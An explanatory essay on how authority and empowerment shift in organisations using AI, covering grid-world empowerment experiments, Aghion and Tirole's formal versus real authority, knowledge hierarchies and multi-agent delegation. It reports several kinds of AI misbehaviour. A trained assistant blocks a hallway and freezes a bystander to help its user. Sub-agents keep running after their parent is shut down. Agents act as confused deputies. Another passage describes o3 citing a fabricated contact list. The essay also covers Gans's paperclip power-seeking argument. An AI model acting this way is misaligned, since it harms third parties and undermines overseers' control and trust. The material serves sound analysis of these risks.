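$$\mathfrak{E}_n=\frac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\text{own effect}}{\text{sensor noise}+\text{others' effects}}\right),$$

where each quantity is a variance. Take two agents, A and B, with invented numbers. Each has an effect of 15 on its own state, the sensor noise is 1, and each agent's actions also spill over onto the other with an effect of 4. Multiplying an agent's budget by ten multiplies both its own effect and its spillover by ten.

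| Situation | A (bits) | B (bits) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Each agent's actions spill over | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| The same, but A has ten times the budget | 2.48 | 0.22 | 2.70 |
| The same, but both have ten times the budget | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.22 |

The agents have no goals that could conflict, yet spillover alone halves each agent's empowerment. When A gets stronger, A gains 1.48 bits and B loses 0.78, so the total rises by 0.70 bits. Someone who measured only B would miss this increase and conclude that power had simply moved from B to A. If B gets stronger in response, both end up only slightly better off than before either got stronger. Reducing the spillover would help them far more, and with no spillover A could have ten times the budget without reducing B's empowerment.

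Whether another agent's actions are noise depends on what people know about them. If a colleague says in advance when she will need the server, she still takes it up, but others can plan around her. The agents in Shah and colleagues' model do not talk to one another, and each chooses its next move as if the others were about to do nothing, so the model probably overestimates interference among people who can coordinate.

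Shah and colleagues tried the method on two pendulums whose tips were joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent could twist only its own pendulum's hinge, and its empowerment was its capacity to influence that pendulum's angle. The researchers varied how much torque each agent could apply and recorded which pendulums came within one radian of upright.

When both agents were selfish and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could get upright together and have high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent has. Neither agent ever got upright with less than about 0.5 units of torque.

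The researchers then had the right-hand agent act to maximize the left-hand agent's empowerment, while the left-hand agent stayed selfish. The left-hand agent got upright over a much larger range of strengths, including some at which it could not have done so alone. The stronger the helper was, the weaker the other agent could be and still get upright. When both agents were selfish, a strong neighbour had kept the weaker one down. Both trials used the same tendon and torques, so the difference came from what the strong agent used its strength for.

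Agents that help another agent can lose power themselves. Shah and colleagues also simulated a flock of 100 agents in which 99 acted to increase the empowerment of one "leader". The leader's empowerment rose, and it flew against the rest of the flock. The others lined up with one another and gave up their freedom to choose a direction. This is about as close as their simulations come to a hierarchy, with many agents serving one, and the 99 did lose power, though each was following its own rule and nobody forced them.

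Agents can also lose empowerment without any other agent gaining it. In an ordinary simulated flock, where each bird turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, average empowerment fell steadily as the birds came to fly the same way, and no bird gained. When Shah and colleagues let 125 selfish agents steer for themselves, the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. A department in which every analyst copies the others' methods might lose power in a similar way, without the head gaining any.

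### An assistant, a user and a bystander

In the pendulum experiment, the strong agent had only one other agent to help or hinder. Yang and colleagues add a third agent. Their assistant serves only the user, but a second person, the bystander, shares the space. Both people are simulated. Each has a goal square on a small grid, collects a reward of 1 for reaching it, and then gets a new goal square. Neither person's reward depends on the other's, which removes the conflict built into Harris's goals, though both may still want to pass through the same hallway.

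The assistant does not know either person's goal. Yang and colleagues reward it for increasing the user's empowerment, on the theory that someone with more control over her future can pursue her own goals. Designers like this approach because it avoids the risk of guessing a person's goals wrongly. Some assistants in the experiments had simpler objectives of the same kind, based on how many choices the user has.

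Yang and colleagues measure effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions actually carry about the state some steps later, given how everyone behaves. Klyubin's empowerment is the most information those actions could carry. Someone with four open doors who always walks through the same one therefore has 2 bits of Klyubin's empowerment but no effective empowerment.

The bystander's effective empowerment $E_B$ changes as the assistant moves things around, so Yang and colleagues add it up over time, with later steps counting for less:

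$$J_B(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t E_B(S_t;\pi)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the assistant's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and $S_t$ is the state of the grid at step $t$. They then compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant $\pi^{\text{ref}}$, such as one that acts at random:

$$D_B=J_B(\pi^{\text{ref}})-J_B(\pi).$$

If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

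Older measures of an AI system's side effects are often based on which states can still be reached, so they would miss some effects that this definition covers. Suppose an assistant decides when the only door to the archive opens. The bystander still gets in fairly often, so the archive remains reachable, but she no longer controls when.

### The theorem on trade-off actions

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. They define a trade-off action as one that, compared with what the reference assistant would do, raises the user's long-run empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$, both greater than zero. Let $\eta$ measure how much more often the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant does, added up over the states it visits. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most that the bystander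 gains from everything else the trained assistant does. Then

$$\eta\,\delta_B>\epsilon_{\text{out}}\quad\text{implies}\quad D_B>0.$$

For example, suppose the trained assistant takes three more trade-off actions than the reference would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5. She loses at least 1.5 in total. If she gains at most 1 from everything else, she ends up with less empowerment than before.

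The theorem shows little more than that the bystander loses overall if her losses are larger than her gains. The user's gain $\delta_U$ does not appear in the inequality, so an assistant that harmed the bystander just as often for no reason would satisfy it equally well. The user's gain matters because it explains why an assistant would keep choosing actions that harm the bystander. The theorem does not establish how often such trade-off actions exist, or whether the assistant has another action that helps the user as much without harming the bystander. Yang and colleagues allow that some actions may benefit both people, so experiments have to settle both questions.

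### What happened in the grids

The experiments run in Disempower-Grid, a set of small worlds with walls and movable boxes. Yang and colleagues first trained the user and the bystander alongside an assistant that acted at random, so that both learned how the world worked. They then froze what the two had learned and trained the assistant.

In one hand-designed layout, boxes shut the user into a corner and the bystander needs a narrow hallway. The assistant learns to push a box to its right, which frees the user and blocks the hallway. It could pull the box back afterwards, but never does. The user would gain just as much if the assistant stepped aside and left the box alone, so helping the user doesn't require harming the bystander. The assistant's objective gives it no reason to prefer the harmless way of helping, and it happens to learn the harmful one.

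They built similar examples for assistants with other abilities.

| What the assistant could do | What it did in the example |
|---|---|
| Walk around, and push or pull boxes next to it | Blocked the hallway with a box and left it there |
| Walk around and push boxes, but not pull them | Helped the user less, and disempowered the bystander to a similar degree |
| Move any box, without having a body of its own | Disempowered the bystander, though it could not stand in anyone's way |
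| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for four steps | Learned to freeze the bystander, and did so more often as training went on |

In the last result, the more the assistant used the freeze, the more empowerment the user had and the less the bystander had, even though the assistant's objective did not mention the bystander. This may be because, in Shah and colleagues' model, a moving bystander adds noise to the channel between the user's actions and the future, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. An assistant whose objective is to empower the user therefore has an incentive to stop other people's actions from affecting the future.

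To check whether the people's goals were responsible, Yang and colleagues made 110 variations of the first layout by moving the goals and a key but keeping the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, including ones where the two people had different goals, so the layout of the space mattered much more than the goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from pushing the box there.

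One hallway is little evidence of how common the problem is, so they also generated 400 layouts by computer and trained assistants with different abilities and objectives in them. Disempowerment occurred in 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the kind of assistant. The rate changed a great deal with the assistant's objective even when the layouts stayed the same, which suggests that a bottleneck makes harm possible but whether it happens depends largely on what the assistant is rewarded for.

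More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the hand-designed examples help explain why. An assistant that can only push boxes may have one way to free the user, and it can't pull the box back if it ends up in the wrong place. One that can also pull has more ways to help, some of which leave the hallway clear. An assistant with no body never blocks a corridor by standing in it. But the ability to freeze people gives an assistant a new way to hurt the bystander and no new way to help her. The harm therefore depends on which ability an assistant gains and whether its objective gives it any reason to use that ability harmlessly. Yang and colleagues conclude that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant could help the user and do less unintended harm to the bystander.

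The rates are much weaker evidence of how often real assistants disempower people. The generator boxed the user in at the start and kept the bystander's path clear, so the user had plenty to gain, the bystander had plenty to lose, and the assistant had little opportunity to help the bystander by accident. If both had started boxed in, clearing the boxes might often have freed them both. Real workplaces have bottlenecks, such as meeting rooms, server time and the attention of a busy boss, but nobody has measured how often those workplaces resemble these grids.

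The published rates also depend on the reference assistant, which acts at random. It gets in people's way and pushes boxes around, so it may already reduce the bystander's empowerment. If so, a trained assistant might look worse compared with no assistant than the published rates suggest. It might look better if the random pushing tends to open paths for the bystander. The comparison with a random assistant shows how much harm training adds, but someone deciding whether to bring in an assistant would want a comparison with no assistant.

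### Rewarding the assistant for helping both

An obvious remedy is to train the assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and it worked better than they expected. The bystander's empowerment rose in about half of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. (The paper reports a rise in 52 per cent, but one version also counts 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, which is 48 per cent.) Where it rose, it was only about 2 per cent higher than with a random assistant.

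Across the 106 layouts, the user collected significantly less reward with this assistant than with one built to help only her, and the bystander collected significantly more. Yang and colleagues doubt that an assistant that leaves its user worse off is a good one, since its job is to help her.

In the original layout, both people had more empowerment and more reward with the joint objective than with a random assistant. Protecting the other person meant that the user gained less than she would have with an assistant devoted entirely to her, and only that comparison seems to support the idea of a fixed stock.

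The trial also doesn't show how much of the user's loss was unavoidable. A plain sum gives the two people equal weight, so the assistant will give up one bit of the user's empowerment whenever the bystander gains slightly more than one bit. It does this even when it could have left the bystander alone without reducing the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues mention objectives that multiply the bystander's empowerment by an adjustable weight, but they did not test a range of weights. A small weight might be enough to make the assistant step aside instead of pushing the box, while the user keeps nearly all the help she was getting. The calculation gets harder with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do, and the designer of the objective must also decide whose losses count for more.

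### When the bystander works below the user

Neither the user nor the bystander in these experiments gives the other orders, and the bystander has no way to object. Yang and colleagues held both people's behaviour fixed to show that disempowerment can arise in the simplest case, and they accept that real people might adapt. A person who found the hallway blocked every day might set out earlier, move the box herself or complain. Adapting could reduce her losses, but it could also hide them if she stopped making trips through the hallway and nobody noticed.

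A subordinate can also be a bystander. If the head of the department has an assistant to manage her calendar, the six analysts are bystanders to it, like the manager's team in Yang and colleagues' example. Their position makes some remedies harder, because an analyst can ask a colleague to give up a room more easily than she can ask the head, and she may not know that an assistant made the booking. The head may notice only that her own week has become easier.

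But unlike the user in the grid, the head has a reason to care about the analysts, because she needs their forecasts. If the analysts can't meet, the forecasts get worse, and the head eventually notices. An assistant meant to give the head more control over her *results*, rather than her own calendar, would have to treat the analysts' freedom to work as part of her power. The user in the grid never needed the bystander for anything, so the assistant could block the hallway without hurting the user.

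## Delegation: who has the right to decide and who decides

Until Monday, a department head has to approve every assignment that the planning system makes. If she checks each one against what she knows about the work, she decides who does what. If she approves the whole list without reading it, the system already decides, and ending the approval requirement on Monday only makes this official.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They note that shareholders have limited control over a company's board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. In each case, the people with the right to refuse know less than the people below them.

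### A superior, a subordinate and a project

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. They have at least three candidate projects, which look alike until somebody investigates. At least one would be very bad for each party, so neither wants to pick blindly. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability $E$, and the subordinate learns this with probability $e$.

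If the superior knows, she chooses her favourite. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts it because she expects it to be better for her than doing nothing. She could overrule him, but she has no basis for choosing anything else. If neither knows, they do nothing. The three probabilities add up to one:

$$\underbrace{E}_{\text{superior decides}}+\underbrace{(1-E)\,e}_{\text{subordinate decides}}+\underbrace{(1-E)(1-e)}_{\text{nothing happens}}=1.$$

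The middle term is the subordinate's real authority. He has no formal authority at all.

Suppose he gets 1 from his own favourite project and, on average, $\beta$ from hers. Aghion and Tirole call $\beta$ a measure of congruence, meaning how well her choices suit him. Before subtracting the cost of his effort, his expected payoff is $E\beta+(1-E)e$.

As an invented example, suppose the subordinate finds out half the time ($e=0.5$) and a new AI tool raises the superior's $E$ from 0.6 to 0.9.

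| | Before the tool ($E=0.6$) | With the tool ($E=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Superior decides | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Subordinate decides | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Nothing happens | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Subordinate's payoff if $\beta=0.8$ | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Subordinate's payoff if $\beta=0.2$ | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The subordinate loses three quarters of his real authority in both cases, but he is better off if the superior's choices suit him well enough ($\beta>e$) and worse off if they don't ($\beta<e$). Whenever the superior learns something from the tool that she would not otherwise have known, the subordinate gets $\beta$ for certain instead of a chance $e$ of getting 1. A subordinate who seldom knows what to do (low $e$) therefore loses little, if anything, when the superior is better informed.

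A higher payoff doesn't make up for everything he has lost, because his authority also protected him against a change in what either of them wants. If $\beta$ later falls from 0.8 to 0.2, he gets 0.23 instead of the 0.32 he would have had without the tool.

The probability that the superior decides rises by 0.30. Half of that increase comes from occasions when the subordinate would have decided, and the other half from occasions when neither would have known what to do. When the superior knows more, the two can therefore make more decisions in total.

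Transferring the formal right to decide, without changing what anyone knows, works differently. Before the tool arrives, a subordinate with that right would decide whenever he knew, with probability 0.50, and the superior's suggestion would prevail only when she alone knew, with probability 0.30. The transfer raises his probability of deciding by 0.30 and lowers hers by the same amount, so here he gains the decisions she loses. The right matters only when both of them know, because otherwise whoever knows decides.

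Aghion and Tirole assume that $\beta$ is positive, so the superior's favourite project is on average good for the subordinate too. If $\beta$ were −0.5, the tool would reduce the analyst's payoff from −0.10 to −0.40. Aghion and Tirole note that organisations usually let people quit in such cases. An analyst who could not afford to quit would be subservient.

### Why a subordinate may stop trying

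So far $e$ has stayed at 0.5, but the subordinate chooses how hard to investigate. His extra work pays off only if the superior doesn't know, so he works up to the point where

$$(1-E)\,b=g_A'(e).$$

Here $b$, equal to 1 in the example, is his benefit from his favourite project, and $g_A'(e)$ is his marginal disutility of effort. As $E$ rises, the left side shrinks and so does his effort.

Suppose his effort reduces his payoff by $0.4e^2$. He chooses $e=0.5$ when $E$ is 0.6, as in the table, and 0.125 when $E$ is 0.9. At the higher $E$, his real authority falls to about 0.01, whereas it would have been 0.05 if he had kept his effort at 0.5. If $\beta$ is 0.2, his payoff, including the reduction for effort, falls from 0.22 to about 0.19. It would have fallen to 0.13 if his effort had not changed.

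The superior can lose more from the subordinate's reduced effort than she gains from knowing more. Suppose she gets 1 from her own favourite and 0.8 from his, and her $E$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6. He cuts his effort from 0.875 to 0.5, and her payoff falls from 0.79 to 0.76, even before she counts her own effort. A further rise in $E$ to 0.9 raises her payoff to 0.91, because she then hardly needs him.

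A superior might therefore want to promise not to look too closely, but her subordinates would have little reason to believe her. Aghion and Tirole show that she should take on so many subordinates that she is overloaded, because they can then see that she has no time to interfere. Aghion and Tirole add that leisure would be better for her than overload, but nobody would believe that she would keep choosing it. If an AI tool relieves her overload, her subordinates lose this reason to believe that she won't interfere.

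Subordinates can also respond by withholding information, so a head who keeps formal authority can end up knowing less. An analyst who already knows something that would help the head investigate gains from sharing it only if $\beta$ is greater than $e$. If she had the formal right to decide, she would not have this reason to hide it, because the head could not use it to overrule her.

These results apply to work where nobody knows the right decision in advance. If the task is to stop managers embezzling, everyone knows what counts as wrong, and closer supervision makes managers behave better. The model is mostly theoretical. Aghion and Tirole support it with examples from large companies and admit that real authority is hard to measure. For instance, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates is misleading, because a subordinate who expects a refusal may never ask.

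### When the level above loses

Authority can also move downwards. After Monday the planning system no longer needs approval, but the head can presumably still reverse an assignment she dislikes. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Reversing a decision is harder once people have begun to carry it out, so she will do it only when an assignment is important, which leaves the rest under the system's control.

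A manager could also lose control over which projects are chosen. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) describes a model by Jin Li, Niko Matouschek and Michael Powell, in which a manager depends on an employee who knows which project is best for the firm but may prefer another. She cannot reward good advice with money, so she promises him more freedom to choose later projects if his recommendations turn out well, and less if they turn out badly.

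At first, the subordinate's prospects improve or worsen with his record. But the boss has to keep promising him more to keep him motivated, and eventually she has to give him either complete freedom or none, accepting everything he recommends from then on or rejecting it all. Once he has complete freedom, she has nothing left to offer him, and he no longer has a reason to put the firm first. The best she can do is delay this as long as possible.

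Kellogg Insight gives the example of the Sears catalogue, which once brought in a huge part of the American retailer's revenue. Sears gave its catalogue division more power year after year. By the early 1990s the division was losing a lot of money, and the company's leaders knew they should overrule it but couldn't.

One case that fits a model is weak evidence for it, and this model applies only where managers can't reward good advice in some other way. In the model, a manager who promises away her authority ends up with less than she started with. But if she had broken her promises or made none, she would have had worse advice all along, and the firm would have done worse.

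A firm can give an AI system wider permissions after a good year without promising it anything, and can then withdraw them without breaking its word. Withdrawing them may still be difficult if the firm's staff have forgotten how to do the work.

### Would an AI system create a stronger subordinate?

An AI system that delegates to other AI systems could also lose power to them. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this danger might stop a very capable system from becoming more powerful. He starts from Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over all the world's resources to make more.

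Gans models an economy in which stronger agents can take whatever weaker ones have. An agent that switches on a new AI faces a control problem if the AI is stronger than the agent, has different interests, and wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker possess. People face this problem when they switch on a powerful AI, and an AI would face it if it switched on another.

The argument then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on separate, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in gaining power. Suppose the paperclip AI, which has no power of its own, switches on such a specialist. The specialist takes all the resources it can, including the paperclip AI's, and uses them to gain more power. The paperclip AI ends up making no paperclips, so it is better off never switching the specialist on.

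The paperclip AI would still switch on an AI that researches better ways of making paperclips. The research AI has no power to seize anything, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. The research AI would not switch on a power specialist either, for the same reason as the paperclip AI. Gans concludes that AIs of this kind would have to get everything by voluntary trade and could not make people worse off.

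The refusal depends on power being scarce. In the model, total resources are fixed and the strongest agent takes them, so a stronger subordinate can only be a threat. Research lets an agent do more with the same resources, so the paperclip AI accepts a research subordinate.

Gans doubts that the paperclip AI could avoid the problem by giving the specialist the goal of handing over what it collects. The specialist could never be sure that it had enough power to finish the job, so it would keep resources back to gain more power. He takes more seriously the possibility that an AI could improve itself while keeping its original goals. It would then need no separate subordinate, and the paperclip disaster would again be possible. He says his paper cannot settle whether an AI could do this.

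The argument also assumes that the AI foresees all of this, so it offers little reassurance about systems that can create a dangerous subordinate but can't predict what it will do. And the model starts with only one AI. If there were two rivals, each might take the risk for fear that the other would.

### How much people already leave to AI systems

People who use AI assistants keep the formal authority to decide, since they can ignore any answer. *Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence of how often they let the assistant decide anyway. It draws on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

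A small Claude model first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger one then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". It checked whether each conversation could give the user false beliefs, and whether the user left Claude to make moral judgements, or to make decisions and take actions that depended on the user's own values. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard because it treats "moderate" and "severe" as close enough.

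A severe risk of false beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. The third kind is closest to a transfer of real authority. In its severe form, users left many decisions in different parts of their lives to Claude, which happened in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send them, and seem to have sent them almost unchanged, leaving Claude to choose the words and the timing.

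These ratings measure risk. Signs that users had actually acted against their own values, such as later regret, appeared in about 1 in 5,500 conversations (0.018 per cent). The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

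Users gave the riskier conversations more approval than average. This could mean that people like being told what to do and suffer for it later, or that many want to leave some decisions to others. The share of risky conversations in user feedback also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

The low rate for software reflects the study's definition, which doesn't count leaving a technical choice to Claude as disempowering. Programmers still leave some decisions to Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

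Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Aghion and Tirole's model would suggest the opposite if expertise only raised $E$, because a superior who knows more leaves less to the subordinate. Perhaps experts give clearer instructions, so Claude's choices are closer to the ones they would have made.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure that comes closer to real authority within an organisation. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to produce the ratings.

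Outside checks on the September figures would be useful because they come from the company they describe. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks from automated AI research. It concluded that the report's survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the survey framed its questions. That criticism concerned a different measure from the September figures.

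Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, Claude's share could have risen to that level without people leading fewer projects. For example, if people led 99 out of 100 projects in February and 99 again in August, Claude could reach 26 per cent by leading 35 projects in August. The published percentages do not show whether this happened.

Tests of an AI system's ability don't show who decides. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems reproduced the results of published research about 20 per cent of the time on one benchmark in 2024, and had reached the top of the benchmark's scale fifteen months later. But a system that reproduces a study on request has not decided that the study was worth reproducing.

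### Limits on authority in chains of AI agents

The planning system might itself delegate, by starting other AI agents for particular tasks. A common proposal is that a sub-agent may never hold more authority than the agent that delegated to it. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical work without experiments, states the rule as

$$\mathcal{B}_j\subseteq\mathcal{B}_{i\to j},$$

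where $\mathcal{B}_j$ is the set of everything that sub-agent $j$ may do and $\mathcal{B}_{i\to j}$ is what agent $i$ granted it. Authority can shrink along the chain but cannot grow. If several parties set hard limits, the sub-agent may do only what all of them allow.

Suppose the planning system may book 100 hours of computing time and lets a sub-agent book 10. The sub-agent may let a third agent book 5 hours, but not 20. The planning system may still book all 100 hours itself, so it loses no permission by delegating, though the hours are limited.

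A sub-agent can stay within these limits on its authority and still decide badly, for example by wasting its 10 hours. Ferreira calls the result agency loss, meaning the value of the best permitted action minus the value of the action the agent took, both judged by what the person in charge authorised it to achieve.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also recommends narrowing authority at each step. It describes several failures that call for further controls, including the "confused deputy", in which an agent that lacks a permission asks one that has it to act on its behalf. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to read salary records could ask one that is. Checking each agent's own permissions would not catch this, because the second agent is allowed to read the records. The report therefore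 recommends that the system check, at every sensitive action, whether the person in charge has approved the request. Language models are especially prone to this failure because their training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority of whoever writes a prompt.

Sub-agents can also outlast the agent above them. If somebody shuts down the planning system but not the agents it started, those agents may carry on with their tasks unsupervised, each within its limits. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass down the whole chain, and that sub-agents have a time limit in case it doesn't.

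The rule also doesn't limit real authority. A sub-agent that may only read files and write summaries can still determine what the planning system does, if that system has no other source of information. Reid and colleagues describe a case from mid-2025 in which AI agents from different companies were organising an event together. OpenAI's o3, which had no formal authority over the other agents, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one.

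People at the top of a chain can lose real authority because the agents below them produce too much to check. Reviewers who face hundreds of requests come to trust the system's output and approve requests by reflex, as the head does with her list on Friday afternoon. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the requests and counting how many the reviewers catch, which would give a rough estimate of $E$. A head who catches six of ten planted errors has some control over what she approves, but if she catches none, the planning system is making the decisions.

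## Knowledge and technology: what moves decisions up or down a firm

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior and a subordinate compete over decisions partly because they want different projects. Decisions can also move between levels when everyone wants the same result, because learning an answer and asking someone else for it both take time and effort. A century ago, an ambassador to a distant country could decide matters of war and peace, since consulting his government took too long. Once communication became easier, ministers at home made those decisions, and ambassadors became more like spokesmen. Nurses, by contrast, can now look up enough to diagnose many complaints that used to need a doctor. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues use these examples in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2013; final version in *Management Science*,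 2014) to argue that information technology moves decisions down a hierarchy and communication technology moves them up.

### Garicano's knowledge hierarchy

The theory behind their argument comes from Garicano's *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (2000). Learning is expensive, so it would be wasteful for everyone in a firm to learn everything. If people could always tell who had the answer to a problem, they would go straight to the right specialist, just as they call an electrician about faulty wiring. When they can't tell, a hierarchy reduces how much people have to learn. Workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to managers, who specialise in the rare or difficult ones.

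Bloom and colleagues use a simplified version with two levels. Line up all the problems a worker might meet, from the most common to the rarest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Teaching her to solve every problem up to the point $z$ costs $az$. She then solves a share $F(z)$ of the problems that actually come up, and passes the rest to a manager. If she passed up everything, her questions would take a fraction $h$ of the manager's time. If a manager costs the firm $K$, the firm chooses the $z$ that minimises its cost per worker, apart from her wage:

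$$a z + h\,[1-F(z)]\,K.$$

The first part is the cost of teaching the worker, and the second is the cost of the manager's time that the worker uses. When learning gets cheaper ($a$ falls), the firm teaches the worker more, and she passes less up to the manager. When asking gets cheaper ($h$ falls), teaching saves less of the manager's time, so the firm teaches the worker less and she passes more up.

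As an invented example, suppose each worker meets 100 problems a week, and a manager can answer 200 questions a week. (The calculation uses $a=0.4$, $h=0.5$, $K=0.8$ and $1-F(z)=(1-z)^2$.)

| | Problems a worker solves | Problems she passes up | Workers per manager | Questions each manager answers | Cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 75 | 25 | 8 | 200 | 0.30 |
| Learning costs a fifth less | 84 | 16 | 12.5 | 200 | 0.26 |
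| Each question takes a fifth less time | 61 | 39 | 6.4 | 250 | 0.28 |
| Both | 75 | 25 | 10 | 250 | 0.24 |

Cheaper learning and quicker answers to workers' questions both save the firm money, so the savings don't show whether workers decide more or less. When learning gets cheaper, workers solve some of the problems that managers used to solve. The firm employs fewer managers, but those who remain decide as much as before, because each has more workers and still answers 200 questions a week. If each question takes less time instead, a manager answers 50 more questions a week and each worker solves 14 fewer problems.

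In this model the list of problems is fixed and somebody always solves each one, so one of the two levels can decide more only if the other decides less. But if easier learning also let the firm take on work that nobody there could do before, workers and managers could both make more decisions.

In *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005) theorise that less skilled people in organisations ask others for directions and so learn less than they would if they worked alone. More skilled people can apply their knowledge through large teams. A worker may well earn more inside the firm than outside it but become less able to leave and do the work herself.

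### A test in manufacturing firms

Bloom and colleagues tested the theory with a telephone survey of plant managers in the summer of 2006. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers knew nothing about how well the firms were doing. The researchers could match about 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries with commercial records of the software each firm used.

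They measured a plant manager's autonomy by how much she could invest without approval from headquarters, and by who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. They counted workers as autonomous only if the workers mostly decided both the pace of work and who did which task. Workers met this standard in about 8 per cent of the firms.

The researchers used two kinds of software as signs that information was easy to get. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) puts a firm's data on production, orders, stocks and finance into one system, which helps plant managers. Computer-assisted design and manufacturing (CAD/CAM) helps workers solve production problems. The researchers used an intranet, here a private data link between a firm's sites, as the sign that communication was easy. ERP could also help headquarters send instructions, so they checked its use in a separate survey of 431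 firms in Germany and Poland. On a five-point scale, IT managers gave ERP an average of 3.8 for providing top managers with better information and 2.8 for passing on their instructions faster.

The table gives the estimated differences between firms with and without each technology, after adjustment for size, industry, country, education and several other factors.

| Technology | Plant manager's autonomy | Workers' autonomy | People reporting to the plant manager |
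|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | 0.19 standard deviations higher | | |
| CAD/CAM | | About 10 percentage points more likely | About 28 per cent more |
| Intranet | 0.19 standard deviations lower | About 4 points less likely, but not statistically significant | No clear difference |

The evidence is better for plant managers than for workers. The estimated link between intranets and workers' autonomy could be due to chance, though it became marginally significant in some alternative versions of the analysis. Only about 3 per cent of the firms' sites used CAD/CAM, so the estimate for CAD/CAM depends on few plants. The data on workers' autonomy also came from plant managers, who may not see it as their workers do.

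The opposite signs for ERP and intranets are the strongest evidence for the theory. Both should have been associated with more autonomy for plant managers if they mainly helped plants coordinate, or with less if they mainly helped headquarters monitor its managers. Computers per employee had no clear relationship with autonomy, which fits the theory because a computer makes it easier both to look things up and to ask someone else.

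A firm that already trusted its plant managers might also have been more likely to buy ERP, so Bloom and colleagues used firms' distance from Walldorf, the German town where the leading ERP company SAP has its headquarters, to estimate ERP's effect. Firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to adopt ERP, and distance should not affect who makes decisions in any other way. For intranets, they used differences in the price of data lines between countries. Both methods supported the direction of the original results, but the estimated effect of ERP rose tenfold, from 0.19 to 1.88 standard deviations, in a sample of only 161 firms. An effect that large is hard to believe, and the researchers admit that these methods had less statistical power than they would like. The results are therefore better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

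In their survey of the field, *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg write that the early empirical work has supported many of the theory's main implications. They helped develop the theory, so they are not neutral judges.

Technology can also take decisions from workers without giving them to managers. Bloom and colleagues consider a machine that solves the most common problems by itself. The worker then solves fewer problems, while the manager solves as many as before. AI systems can take over a much wider range of problems than a machine tool can, and can also answer the questions that workers used to take to managers.

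### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to Garicano's hierarchy. Each person has a fixed amount of knowledge $z$, which is the share of problems she can solve alone. She can work by herself, or join a firm in which one "solver" helps several workers. Each question takes $h$ of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A worker with knowledge $z$ asks about a share $1-z$ of her problems, so a solver has time for

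$$n(z)=\frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

such workers. Firms compete until none makes a profit, and each solved problem is worth 1.

AI agents run on rented computing power and all have the same knowledge. If the agents can work alone, firms can use them as workers or as solvers. Ide and Talamàs give the example of the payments company Klarna, which automated the work of more than 700 customer service agents. If the agents can only advise, like a tool that suggests code to a programmer, they answer workers' questions but cannot take on a job themselves. Most real systems fall in between. The legal tool Harvey, for example, can review contracts but cannot argue a case in court.

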